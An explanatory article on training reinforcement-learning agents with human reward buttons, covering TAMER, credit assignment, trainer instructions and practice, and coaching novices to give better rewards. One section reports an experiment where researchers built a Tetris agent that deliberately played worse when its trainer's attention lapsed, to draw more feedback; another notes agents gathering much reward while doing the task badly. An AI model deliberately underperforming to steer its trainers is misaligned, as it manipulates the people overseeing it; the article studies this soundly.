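# Preparing human trainers and designing reward buttons for reinforcement learning

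## Training an agent by reward buttons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. In most applications, a programmer writes a formula for the rewards before learning starts. A person, called the trainer, can also supply them live by watching the agent and pressing one button for behaviour worth repeating and another for behaviour worth dropping. The computer scientist W. Bradley Knox called this method interactive shaping in his 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, and argued that it suits people who cannot program and who may not know in detail how to do the task themselves.

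*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) describes sessions of this kind. The trainer stands near a wheeled robot named Nexi and holds a presentation remote with one button worth +1 and another worth −1. Every couple of seconds the robot turns left, turns right, rolls forward or stays still. To teach it to come to an object on the floor, the trainer presses the positive button when it rolls towards the object and the negative button when it turns away. The robot has not been programmed to approach anything, and the presses are the only evaluation it gets. With the same remote and learning program, the trainer also taught it to turn its back to the object. Knox was the only trainer, so the sessions show that the method can work on a robot when an expert trains it, but not how well it would work for a newcomer.

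### States, actions, reward and discounting

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a model in which time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning the facts its choice can depend on. Nexi's state consisted of the distance in metres and the angle from the robot to the object. The agent takes one of the available actions, and the state changes, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means improving that rule.

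Reward is the number an agent receives for taking an action in a state. It can be negative, as when a trainer presses a button to punish the agent. In interactive shaping, human reward is a person's approval or disapproval converted into a number. The reward interface is the device and screen through which the trainer gives feedback. The reward mapping is the rule, such as "left button, +1; right button, −1", that turns an input into a number or other learning signal.

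An agent that looks ahead does not chase the next reward alone. It tries to maximise its return, a weighted sum of the rewards to come. For an agent that takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards, the expected return is

Q(s, a) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …],

where s₀ and a₀ are the starting state and action, R is the reward function and E is the average over chance. The number γ is the discount factor. It lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later reward counts. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its value; with γ = 0.9 it keeps about 35 per cent. With γ = 0 only the reward for the present action counts, and researchers call an agent with γ at or near 0 myopic.

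The length of a step matters as much as γ. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014; published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015) gives the example of a prosthesis controller with γ = 0.99 and steps of 5 milliseconds. Although that γ looks far-sighted, a reward one second ahead keeps only about 13 per cent of its value.

Tasks also differ in whether they end. In an episodic task, the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or a failure state, and a new one starts from a state that does not depend on how the last one finished. Reward in the new episode cannot count towards anything the agent did in the old one. A continuing task has no such break, and reward keeps accruing. Knox and Stone used both versions of the same maze, a grid of 30 cells in which a simulated robot needs at least 19 moves to reach the goal. In the episodic version, reaching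 the goal ends the episode. In the continuing version, it sends the robot back to the start, so reward on the next lap still adds to the value of the move that completed the last one. In their discounting experiments, this difference determined whether far-sighted agents learned to reach the goal or to stay away from it.

That result depends on the difference between the agent's learning objective, such as maximising the discounted sum of human reward, and the trainer's task objective, such as getting the robot to the goal quickly. This distinction runs through all work on human reward. The agent receives only the reward values and has no access to the task objective. It can therefore collect a lot of human reward while doing the task badly, and Knox and Stone report many cases where this happened. The designer must choose a learning objective under which the rewards people actually give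 lead to the behaviour they want.

### Rating, demonstrating, advising and comparing

A button press rates what the agent has just done. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) contrasts rating with two other ways to teach an agent, demonstration and advice. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, either with their own body or by controlling the agent, and the agent copies them. With advice, the person tells the agent what to do under a given condition, such as turning left when the object is behind it.

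Knox and Stone argued that rating demands less of a trainer than demonstrating or advising. Someone who could never fly a helicopter can still see that a flight went badly, and a person can judge a robot that has too many joints to control with a joystick. Trainers often know that a move was poor but can't say why, so they can rate it even when they have no advice to give. Knox and Stone also thought that rating takes less mental effort, but they offered this as an intuition, did not measure it, and still called it speculation in their later papers.

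The argument against reward buttons is that each press carries little information. A −1 for turning left indicates that left was wrong in that situation, but not which of the other three actions was right. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021), which covers work from 2010 to 2019, reports a comparison by Krening and Feigh in which advice beat positive-or-negative critique on training time, performance and the trainer's experience. The survey adds that people enjoy demonstrating, and that people who rate an agent tend to give an unpredictable signal and to stop once the agent has learned the task. Rating is therefore the method to choose when the trainer can judge the agent's behavior but cannot demonstrate or give advice, or when the hardware allows only a simple signal. It is not obviously the best method when the trainer could do more.

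A trainer can also compare two or more candidates side by side and pick the best. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a procedure of this type, called queries, in which a user chooses the best of a set of candidate reward functions. A comparison shows which candidate is better, but not by how much or whether either is good. A rating has a zero point, with approval above it and disapproval below, and an agent that adds up ratings is sensitive to where the zero lies and how far each rating is from it. Much of the difficulty in designing reward buttons comes from this sensitivity.

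Live rating by ordinary users goes back at least to 2000. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues put a software agent into LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world for chatting, and gave users two commands, "reward" and "punish". Gestures such as "hug" and "spank" also counted, but with less weight. Between May and October 2000 the agent took 63,123 unprompted actions, such as proposing a topic or introducing two users, and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people. Most of them lost interest early, with 218 giving twenty or fewer, while one user gave 594. Cobot learned that user's taste almost perfectly, but average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues attributed the fall to users' changing tastes and to satisfied users who no longer felt the need to give feedback.

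### TAMER step by step

Cobot's designers fed human reward into a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as if it had come from a programmed formula. Knox and Stone thought this wasted the trainer's knowledge. If a formula gives a chess program a point for winning, the program has to work out which of forty moves deserved it. A human trainer who sees a bad move can think ahead to its consequences and object within a second or so. This feedback already takes those consequences into account, and it is delayed only by the time the trainer needs to judge the move and press the button.

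Their algorithm, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), relies on this assumption. It has three parts. Credit assignment determines which recent actions a button press refers to. A learned function, called the reward model, predicts the reward the trainer would give for an action in a state. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

**Credit assignment.** In the 2008 version, the agent played Tetris. Each decision placed a whole falling piece, and the trainer had time to rate one placement before the next, so the program could match feedback to a fixed earlier move. This doesn't work when an agent acts several times a second. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a probability density f for the trainer's delay in responding. If a step began t seconds before the press and ended t′ seconds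 before it, its share of the credit is the area under f between t′ and t, which is the probability that the trainer was reacting to something in that step. The shares add up to 1. Knox and Stone set f to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, since studies of response times suggest that nobody reacts faster.

Suppose each step lasts half a second, the trainer presses the +1 button at 2.1 seconds, and every delay from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds is equally likely. (Nexi's program used this range of delays, though its steps were longer.) The trainer must have been reacting to something between 1.3 and 1.9 seconds, a window of 0.6 seconds. The step from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds covers 0.2 seconds of this window, so it gets one third of the reward. The step from 1.5 to 2.0 seconds covers the other 0.4 seconds and gets two thirds. The step under way when the trainer presses the button gets nothing.

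In the version that Knox and Stone set out in 2014, each step carries a label that starts at 0, and every press adds its share. If the trainer presses +1 again at 2.4 seconds, the window for that press runs from 1.6 to 2.2 seconds, and the labels become:

| Step (seconds) | From the press at 2.1 s | From the press at 2.4 s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
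| 2.0 to 2.5 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Two buttons can therefore produce more than two label values. A label can exceed 1 because several quick presses can add up on the same step, and spreading the credit for a press across steps produces fractions. A step's label can change until no later press could refer to that step. For the step from 1.5 to 2.0 seconds, the label becomes final at 2.8 seconds, and the program then passes it on for modelling.

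The credit each step receives depends on the assumed delays. For one simulated task in 2009, Knox and Stone used a range of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. With that range, the press at 2.1 seconds would have applied to the period from 1.5 to 1.9 seconds, and a single step would have received the whole +1. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that when this sensitivity was tested in Deep TAMER, a later version of the algorithm for video-game images, small changes in the assumed timing could greatly change performance.

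**The reward model.** Each finished step is now an example that pairs a state and an action with a label, so a function can be fitted to these examples by ordinary supervised learning. Knox and Stone write this function as R̂(s, a) and leave its form to the designer, but they say it should generalise, so that the agent can apply a press in one state to similar states it has never visited. They also say it should follow recent feedback more closely than old, because trainers are likely to raise their standards as the agent improves and may stop rewarding a move that they rewarded in the first few minutes.

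A reward model can be simple, as Nexi's was. To predict the reward for rolling forward, the program found the most similar states in which the robot had rolled forward before and averaged their labels. The number of states it used was the square root of the number of past examples of that action, rounded down, so with nine examples it used the nearest three. It also shrank each label towards zero, and shrank it more the farther its state was from the current one. With each of the two state features scaled from 0 to 1, a label of 4/3 at a distance of 0.5 counted as 1 in the average. Knox and colleagues added the shrinkage so that one or two negative presses early in training would not permanently stop the robot from choosing an action.

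The 2009 version uses the whole press instead of making separate labels. It compares the press with the model's prediction for a credit-weighted blend of the steps the press might refer to, then corrects the model by the error. In the example, a model that still predicts 0 for everything is off by 1, and the correction is split between the two candidate steps in a ratio of one to two. When no press arrives, this version makes no correction, since the trainer may have looked away or left satisfied.

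**Choosing the action.** The agent runs the model on each available action and takes the one with the highest prediction. If the predictions in some state are 0.6 for forward, 0.1 for left, 0 for right and −0.2 for staying put, the agent goes forward.

Most learning agents need some randomness in their choices to discover what untried actions would bring. Knox and Stone found that TAMER agents could mostly do without it, because the trainer's feedback pushes them to try other actions. If going forward is wrong in that state, negative presses lower its prediction until it falls below 0.1, and the agent tries left. This fails when the trainer does not know that a better action exists. It also depends on negative presses, so a trainer who is reluctant to use them leaves the agent stuck with its first passable behavior.

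Choosing actions by predicted immediate reward amounts to setting γ to 0. Knox and Stone argued that the agent need not weigh long-term consequences because the trainer has already done so. This makes learning far easier, but the model then contains a policy and no goal. An agent that has learned "left at this corner, straight on at the next" has not learned that there is water at the end of the corridor, so if someone blocks the corridor, its training gives it no basis for choosing another route. Knox and Stone concede that the trainer of such an agent has to micromanage. Their later algorithm, VI-TAMER, keeps the credit assignment and the reward model but passes the predictions to a planner that can look ahead with any γ.

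The first results were good by the standards of 2009. Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared 66 lines on average. An earlier agent that learned without a trainer cleared about 5 lines by its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. TAMER agents learned quickly, but other methods that needed no trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, after thousands of games. Nineteen people also trained a simulated car to climb a hill by rocking back and forth between it and another hill. Their agents learned faster at first than a standard algorithm, which caught up after about five attempts. The trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the others, though there were only four of them.

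These figures come from people who had already practised. The Tetris scores are from each trainer's third run, and Knox and Stone set aside the first run with the car as practice. That was a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but the figures are little evidence of how people do the first time they use the buttons.

### Three choices before the first press

Before a session can start, the experimenter has to decide what to tell the trainer and let them practise, what device will carry the feedback, and what number each input will become. In the maze studies that Knox and Stone published in 2014, trainers watched instruction videos and had a practice session. They gave feedback with two keys on a computer keyboard and were not told that each press counted as 1 or −1.

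Each of these choices affects the agent through the labels. The instruction videos explained that rapid presses send a stronger signal. A trainer who has heard this may press twice where another who liked the move equally presses once, which doubles the label. If a clumsier device than a button adds half a second to the delay, feedback at 2.1 seconds may concern something the agent did at 1.1. A program that still expects delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds will then give two thirds of the credit to the wrong step. The values assigned to the buttons matter most when feedback is mixed. If the press at 2.4 seconds in the example had been negative, the step from 1.5 to 2.0 would have ended with a label of 0, because the praise and blame would have cancelled out. If the designer had made a negative press worth −2, the same two presses would have produced −2/3, and the agent would have learned to avoid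 the action.

Knox and Stone end their article with the caveat that a different reward interface, a different mapping from keys to numbers or different instructions to trainers "might create qualitatively different results", and they say the same of their algorithms and tasks. They had chosen all of these carefully to avoid any overt bias. Their six experiments varied the discount factor, whether the task was episodic or continuing, and how the agent updated its estimates. They did not compare different interfaces, mappings or instructions, so they could not estimate how much these would change the results, or in which direction.

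## Instructions, practice and the trainer's role

First-time trainers can accidentally spoil a session by pressing a button before a move is over, stopping while the agent could still improve, or misjudging moves because they do not know how to do the task well. Experimenters use instructions and practice to prevent these mistakes, and some have published their instructions. Knox and Stone posted the texts that they read aloud or emailed to trainers in 2009 for Tetris and for the simulated car task, mountain car. Their 2014 article on the maze includes the scripts of its instruction videos. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (Moreira, Rivas and colleagues, 2020) describes a fourth protocol, in which people helped a simulated robot arm sort objects by colour and shape.

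In the first three studies, trainers rated the agent with two keys. The people who helped the robot arm instead gave advice by choosing its next action from a menu.

| | Tetris (2009) | Mountain car (2009) | Maze (2014) | Robot arm (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 9, from inside and outside computer science | 19, most with a computer science background | Paid workers on the web | 11 people aged 16 to 24, mostly new to AI |
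| Learning the task | No set exercise | Drive the car until a near-optimal route is clear | Steer the robot to the goal three times | Hear an explanation of the solution |
| Practice at teaching | Two periods, the second as long as the trainer likes | Train three agents, the first for practice | Until the robot reaches the goal twice or takes 200 steps | A lesson in using the interface |
| Advice on feedback | Wait until the move is complete; press repeatedly for strength; two suggestions on strategy | Be consistent and prompt; do not anticipate | Press rapidly for strength; small delays are fine | No time limit on each choice |
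| Aim or incentive | A prize for the best player | The fastest route, not a "good enough" one | 25% more pay for the better half of trainers | Up to 100 pieces of advice |

### Learning the task before teaching it

A trainer compares each move with some idea of how the task should go. In mountain car that idea is easy to get wrong, because the car cannot reach the top without first backing up the opposite hill. A trainer who had not realised this might punish the car whenever it rolled away from the goal, and so teach it to fail. Knox and Stone had trainers drive the car until they knew roughly the fastest route, and told them to notice exactly when the car should change direction. In the maze study, workers had to steer the robot to the goal three times before the web page let them continue.

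Playing first also lets the experimenter measure the trainer's skill. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each played two games of computer bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a fresh agent on the same game for 15 minutes. By the end, every agent matched or beat the human trainers' scores, so the trainers' limited skill at bowling evidently did not limit what they could teach.

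Moreira and colleagues explained the task to participants instead of having them try it. Each participant read an introduction to the scenario, the experiment and the expected results, heard how to solve the problem, and then learned to use the menu. Everyone got the same script, so that they would all understand the task equally well and could spend their time advising the robot instead of exploring its surroundings. They had little time to learn while advising. Each gave 100 pieces of advice in one unbroken run, and because sorting all the objects takes at least 18 actions, the advice ran out within about six attempts.

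After the advice ended, the arm kept learning from a programmed reward formula. Over 300 episodes, the agents with human advisers collected 59 per cent more reward than agents that had learned alone. Advice therefore helped, but the induction's contribution cannot be estimated because every adviser had the same one. Even after the induction, one person started by giving wrong advice, although that agent recovered and still finished far ahead of the unaided one. Agents advised by a previously trained program did slightly better than those with human advisers. The difference was not statistically significant, but Moreira and colleagues attributed it mainly to people needing more time to understand the setup and react.

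### Timing, strength and strategy

In Knox and Stone's Tetris task, a button press made while one piece is falling counts for the piece before it. If a trainer sees the falling piece heading for a perfect gap and rewards it immediately, the reward goes to the previous placement. If that placement left a hole, the agent is rewarded for leaving it. Knox and Stone therefore told trainers to wait until a move was complete before giving feedback.

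The same mistake is harder to avoid in mountain car, where the agent chose an action about every 150 milliseconds. The program credited each press to a period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, so a trainer who pressed in anticipation, just as the car was about to turn, would have rewarded the agent for still accelerating the wrong way. Knox and Stone warned trainers not to do this, and told them that the agent learns best when feedback is consistent and comes very soon after the behaviour. They added that more frequent feedback helps up to a point.

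Workers in the maze study received a more relaxed instruction, that small delays were fine because the robot allowed for them. Each step lasted about 0.8 seconds, and Knox and Stone set the program to assume a delay of only 0.15 to 0.4 seconds. A press therefore counted wholly for the intended move only if it came between 0.4 and 0.95 seconds after that move began, and a press at 1.2 seconds counted entirely for the next move. A worker who took "small delays" to mean a second or two could have taught the robot the wrong lesson while following the instructions.

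All three sets of instructions also covered the strength of feedback. Tetris trainers could press a key several times to strengthen their feedback. Mountain car trainers were told to use single presses and not hold the key down. For the maze, the video's narrator acted out an enthusiastic trainer by repeating "reward" faster and faster, and a caption then told viewers not to be quite that enthusiastic.

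After a first practice period, once the Tetris trainers had got used to the keys, Knox and Stone also gave them two suggestions on when to punish and reward. If the agent had a habit they disliked, the trainers could punish anything related to it. If it was not doing something they wanted, they could punish more often and reward less until the wanted move appeared, and then reward that move heavily. This advice suits TAMER agents, which rely on punishment to make them try something else. It also works against most trainers' tendency to reward more than they punish.

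However, if the experimenter suggests a strategy, such as punishing often, the trainers' data are poor evidence of how people teach without guidance. In the maze study, Knox and Stone let workers decide whether to reward every correct step, reward only reaching the goal or do something else. That was the better choice there because they wanted to find out which learning algorithms suit the reward that people actually give.

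### Trainers who stop too soon

Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. According to Knox and Stone, they said they did not think they could train the agent to play any better. Some may have been right, but a trainer who stops at the first plateau cannot tell whether more feedback would have improved the agent's play.

In the mountain car instructions, Knox and Stone warned trainers that one of the biggest dangers to the results was deciding that an agent was good enough when it could be much better. Getting the car to the goal was not enough. The screen showed how long each attempt had taken, and trainers were to continue for 20 attempts or until they were confident that they could not improve the agent further. They then had to speed up the display and watch another 50 attempts. If the car got stuck, they slowed the display, punished the agent and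 watched 50 more. Trainers repeated the procedure with two more agents, and Knox and Stone told them to expect to get better at it as they went.

Incentives can also keep people trying. The Tetris instructions emailed to AI researchers offered whoever trained the best player a choice between Russian vodka and a good dinner. Only the first proper run counted, and the agent with the highest total over ten games won. In the maze study, the half of the workers whose robots later reached the water fastest earned 25 per cent more. A bonus for half the group probably motivates more people than a single prize, which gives little encouragement to anyone who thinks they are behind. Both schemes rewarded trainers for the agent's results rather than the number of presses, so they had no reason to give excessive feedback.

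The Tetris instructions differed between groups of trainers. The AI researchers received an email that mentioned a prize and asked them to train the agent to their own preference. People from outside computer science had instructions read aloud to them, which mentioned no prize and asked them to show which moves they approved of. Neither passage mentions a score to aim for, although the 2009 article states that trainers were to seek the highest score. Knox and Stone plotted the results separately for trainers with an AI background and trainers with no technical background. Any difference between those curves could come from the instructions as well as from expertise.

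### Screening out trainers

Online workers can collect their pay without trying, so Knox and Stone decided to reject anyone in the maze study who skipped the videos, left the questions unanswered or made no honest attempt to train the robot. They promised not to reject anyone just because the robot performed badly, which gave struggling trainers one less reason to give up.

They also filtered the data afterwards, dropping repeat participants, incomplete records, workers who had mistyped the code that identified their experimental group, and anyone who gave feedback fewer than twice per 100 steps. In the first maze experiment they recruited ten workers for each of five discount factors, and 42 of the 50 remained. Six of the eight removed had trained the two most far-sighted agents, with γ at 0.99 and 1.

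Those agents learned worst in that experiment, so the rule about infrequent feedback could bias the results. A worker who presses twice in 100 steps may never have tried, or may have stopped because their feedback made no difference. In the second case, the rule removes the trainers whose agents failed most completely, which makes the remaining results look better than they should. Knox and Stone did not report how many people each rule removed, so the size of this effect is unknown. The rules removed eight people in all, so the uneven split could also be due to chance.

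### Keeping the numbers from the trainer

Knox and Stone did not tell the maze workers that a press counted as 1 or −1, because they felt that this information would make the experiments less like the uses they had in mind. They wanted an interface through which people produce reward on their own. They thought designers should choose an algorithm that fits human reward rather than expect people to adapt their reward to the algorithm.

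A worker who knew that each reward counted as +1 and each punishment as −1 could start calculating totals as the algorithm does. Suppose the robot walks in a circle and the worker rewards three of its moves and punishes the fourth. The circle is worth +2, so a far-sighted robot may repeat it. A worker who could see that total might add two punishments to cancel it. The robot might then learn well, but this would show that people can design a reward formula when they know its units. It would be little evidence of how a robot learns when someone simply reacts to it with approval and disapproval.

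Trainers who are not told the values of their presses may misunderstand what the presses do. The workers could gather from the video that presses add up, but they could learn that one punishment exactly cancelled one reward only by watching the robot. One man training an agent with γ = 0.9 reported, from watching it, that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

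Knox and Stone were more open with trainers in their 2009 Tetris study. Their program displayed the human reward for the previous piece as a number, and they instructed trainers by email to check that the number changed when they pressed a key. Neither study compared informed trainers with uninformed ones, so the effect of the maze study's secrecy was not measured. Secrecy makes sense in a study of spontaneous feedback, but the argument for it is much weaker when the goal is just a well-trained robot.

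### Custom and controlled comparison

None of the four studies experimentally tested its own protocol. In the maze and robot-arm studies, everyone had the same preparation. The Tetris trainers received one of two versions, depending on their background and not at random. *Deep TAMER* included a second group of nine trainers, who followed the same procedure as the first nine but used the original TAMER algorithm, so the comparison tests the algorithm and not the bowling or the practice.

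The length of practice seems to be set by custom too. Maze workers practised for at most 200 steps, or 2 minutes and 40 seconds. Tetris trainers were told to expect about 10 minutes, and mountain car trainers completed a full training run before the runs that counted. Maze workers also had to show that they could reach the goal, but they didn't have to show that they could teach. Their practice session ended after a set number of steps even if they had been pressing the wrong key throughout.

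Experimental economists have a similar problem with instructions. Freeman, Kimbrough and colleagues (2018), in *Instructions*, surveyed recent laboratory experiments and found that researchers delivered and reinforced instructions in many different ways, reported them inconsistently and had done little to test them. They then ran a single-decision experiment in which they could identify any choice that failed to earn a participant the most money. Such choices were common when the instructions were plain but fairly standard. The task did not involve training agents, but the result is a reason not to assume that people understand the instructions they have been given.

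### Teachers and critics

A controlled experiment has tested one part of a trainer's preparation, their belief about their role. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) had undergraduates practice briefly and then train a TAMER agent to play Tetris. Repeated presses strengthened the feedback, so each placement could receive a whole number from −4 to 4. The researchers randomly assigned the undergraduates to one of two roles. The 27 teachers knew the agent was learning from their feedback. The 30 critics believed they were commenting on a recording of a learning agent, although the agent was actually learning from them.

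The researchers' favoured prediction was that teachers would sharply reduce their feedback once the agent played reasonably well, while critics would keep giving it and so train better agents. In that case, experimenters might have to deceive trainers to get the best training from them. The competing prediction was that teachers would be more engaged, give more feedback and get better results.

Neither prediction came true. The researchers followed each trainer for 720 placements. After every 80, they froze a copy of what the agent had learned and had it play 20 games. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how many lines their agents cleared.

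A result like this can simply mean that a study had too few participants. The researchers therefore calculated a Bayes factor, which here compares how well the data fit "no difference" with how well they fit a range of possible differences. It was 4.28 for the agents' final performance and 4.67 for the frequency of feedback. By convention, a value above 3 counts as substantial evidence, in this case for no difference. The values depend on the range of differences assumed, and they are stronger evidence against a large effect of role than against a small one. Some critics may also have noticed that the "recording" kept improving in the ways they wanted, which would have made the two groups more alike.

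Knox and colleagues concluded that experimenters can tell trainers the truth without losing performance. That conclusion is reasonable, at least for Tetris and students. It also removes a practical excuse for deceiving trainers, which they considered ethically questionable.

Knowing their role was not enough to make people good teachers. In a later count by Knox and Stone, eight of the 27 teachers had agents that could not clear ten lines a game. The nine trainers of 2009, who had two practice runs, had agents that averaged 66 lines by the third game. The extra practice may explain the difference, but several of those trainers were AI researchers, at least some were competing for a prize, and an average can hide individual failures. Isolating the effect of practice would require randomly assigning similar people to shorter or longer practice.

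The same article has some evidence that a few words in the instructions can change how many labels an agent gets. The students in the role experiment gave feedback very often, and the researchers wanted a lower starting rate for their next experiment. They had originally told people to press a key if the agent "has made" a good or bad move, and they changed this to pressing if "you feel it is necessary" to reward or punish it. The new wording no longer makes every good or bad move a reason to press, so trainers can decide that an ordinary good move needs no comment. Trainers with an otherwise identical agent gave feedback less often after the change. This evidence is weaker than the test of roles because it compares two separate experiments whose instructions also differed in other ways.

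### An agent that misbehaves on purpose

The next experiment tried to influence trainers through the agent's behaviour. The researchers expected that an agent which played worse whenever its trainer's attention slipped would get more feedback, and would therefore learn more. They assigned 79 students to three groups:

- In the greedy group (19 people), the agent always made the move with the highest predicted reward, as TAMER agents normally do.
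- In the reactive group (30 people), the agent chose worse moves when its trainer gave less feedback.
- In the yoked group (30 people), the agent also chose worse moves at times, but according to the feedback rate of a matched trainer in the reactive group. This separated the effect of bad play in general from the effect of bad play in response to the trainer.

The agent's measure of the trainer's attention weighted the last few moves most heavily. It was 1 for a trainer who had commented on every placement so far, fell to 0.2 after one placement without comment, and fell to 0.04 after a second in a row. The agent then picked at random from five options that ranged from its best move to its worst. A low measure generally made the worse options more likely, so a trainer who rested for two pieces would soon see some poor Tetris moves.

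The plan backfired. When the researchers tested the trained agents, with all of them now playing their best moves, the greedy group's agents cleared significantly more lines than those of either misbehaving group (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024). The groups did not differ significantly in how often trainers gave feedback.

The researchers then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to clear more than ten lines consistently. They reasoned that a deliberately bad move stands out only when an agent normally plays well. Among these trainers, the reactive group gave more feedback than the greedy group, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The selection also undid much of the benefit of random assignment. It kept 16 of the 19 greedy trainers but only 10 of the 30 in each misbehaving group, partly because removing a trainer also removed their match. The trainers who remained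 in the misbehaving groups may have been unusually diligent people who would have pressed more often with any agent.

The article presents deliberate misbehaviour as a way to increase feedback, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. The evidence that performance fell is better, and Knox and colleagues offer two explanations. Bad moves may have produced examples that helped the agent tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, when it needed to tell the best move from the second best. Or the trainers may have become frustrated and given worse feedback. The researchers proposed testing this by relabelling the same moves with a fixed scoring rule. If the agents still learned poorly, the cause would be the choice of moves rather than the trainers' frustration.

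Later work has repeated the result with fewer qualifications. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) summarises it as showing that an agent can elicit more feedback, with lower performance as the trade-off. But the two effects were found in different sets of trainers. When all trainers were included, performance was lower but feedback rates did not differ significantly. The increase in feedback appeared only among the successful trainers, and their agents performed about equally well in all three groups.

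## Coaching trainers to give better rewards

The instructions in these studies told trainers when to press and how hard, but not which reward to give for a particular move. To teach that, a coach must know the right reward, which depends on the learning program because a number that helps one program can mislead another. Researchers in machine teaching work out what data a given learner needs, and some have used their results to coach people.

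### Machine teaching

Machine teaching is the inverse of machine learning, in which a program looks for a model that fits its data. The teacher already knows which model the learner should end up with and looks for the smallest set of data that will lead the learner to it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows how much data this can save. Suppose a program must learn a cut-off between 0 and 1, say 0.3, from numbers labelled "below" or "above". It needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to place the cut-off to within 0.001. If it can choose which numbers to ask about, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about 10. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two, such as 0.2996 labelled "below" and 0.3004 labelled "above", because a learner that gets both right must put the cut-off between them. The size of the smallest sufficient set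 is called the teaching dimension.

In general, the teacher chooses the data D to minimise

risk(θ̂) + η · cost(D), where θ̂ = A(D).

Here A is the learning algorithm and θ̂ is the model it learns from D. The risk measures how far that model falls short of the target, the cost measures the effort of teaching, and η sets how much the effort counts.

To solve this exactly, the teacher has to know A. Suppose the target is a line through the origin with a slope of 2. A program that uses ordinary least squares would learn it perfectly from the single point (1, 2). Ridge regression, which shrinks slopes towards zero, would learn a slope of only 1 from the same point if its shrinkage weight were 1. The teacher would have to supply (1, 4), which isn't on the line, to get a slope of 2. Similarly, an honest rating does not always teach an agent best.

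Zhu and colleagues argue that a teacher who already has a model may still need to teach it to a learner, because some learners can only learn from examples. A geologist, for instance, cannot copy her knowledge of rock types into a student's head, so she picks informative samples.

The roles can also be reversed, so that a person teaches a program and the program coaches the person. The program isn't given the person's cut-off, but its designer knows what a good pair of examples looks like. The program can therefore show a good pair for a different cut-off, one example just below it and one just above, and the person can apply the pattern to their own.

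### Showing novices the right reward

In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) tried this kind of coaching with 20 novices and a two-jointed robot arm. The screen showed the arm's position as a black dot and its next movement as a red arrow, and trainers dragged a red slider to set the reward. During coaching, a blue bar beside the slider showed the ideal reward, so trainers could see how far off their rewards were.

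The practised skill was reaching a point. The correct reward for a movement was

−0.01 × (distance from the target² + length of the movement²),

with both lengths in millimetres. This formula goes against intuition in two ways. Direction does not matter, so from 35 mm away, a 35 mm movement onto the target and a 35 mm movement away from it both earn −24.5. And a 70 mm leap that lands exactly on the target earns about −98, close to the worst score possible in the exercises. Sun and colleagues wanted to discourage large movements, which can damage the robot, and each step lasted only a hundredth of a second.

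These rewards work because the arm's learning program accounts for future rewards, and a movement away from the target leaves the arm farther out, where the next reward is worse. A TAMER agent, which considers only immediate reward, would learn from the same ideal rewards to stay still, because the shortest movement always earns the least negative reward. Similarly, a trainer who had learned to teach a TAMER agent well, by praising every movement in the right direction, would give this robot the wrong rewards. The novices were therefore learning to reward one type of learner, and what they learned may not carry over to another.

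The method made modest use of machine teaching. The program's estimate of long-term value had eight unknown weights, so it needed at least eight rewarded movements, and Sun and colleagues set the teaching budget at eight. They drew the movements at random instead of searching for the most informative ones to test people on. With the movements fixed, the best a trainer could do was give the correct reward for each. Sun and colleagues argued that the error in the learned weights is proportional to the error in the rewards. However, the inequality they cite gives only an upper limit on the error in the weights, so a trainer can improve the rewards without improving the robot by the same amount.

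Everyone first gave eight rewards for the practised skill and eight for an unpractised one, reaching a line. They then worked through five sets of exercises on the practised skill:

- giving equal rewards to movements of equal length that start at equal distances from the target
- varying only the direction of the movement
- varying only the distance from the target
- varying only the length of the movement
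- rewarding randomly chosen movements.

Finally, they repeated both tests. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned ten people to see the blue bar during the exercises and ten to do the same exercises without it, to separate the effect of the bar from the effect of practice.

| Change in the coached group | Practised skill (point) | Unpractised skill (line) |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the rewards | down 83% (p = 9.78 × 10⁻¹⁴) | down 64% (p = 4.73 × 10⁻⁹) |
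| Error in the robot's trajectory | down 89% (p = 0.013) | down 70% (p = 0.27) |
| Total penalty the robot ran up | down 98% (p = 0.006) | down 91% (p = 0.16) |

The uncoached group did not change significantly on any measure. Coached trainers gave better rewards on both the practised and the unpractised skill. The robot also moved better on the practised skill, but there is only weak evidence that it did on the unpractised one. The article's summary nevertheless presents the 70 per cent as an improvement in robot learning on unseen skills. Sun and colleagues suggest that the test may have been insensitive, because several policies earn the same total reward on the line task, but with ten people, chance is an equally good explanation.

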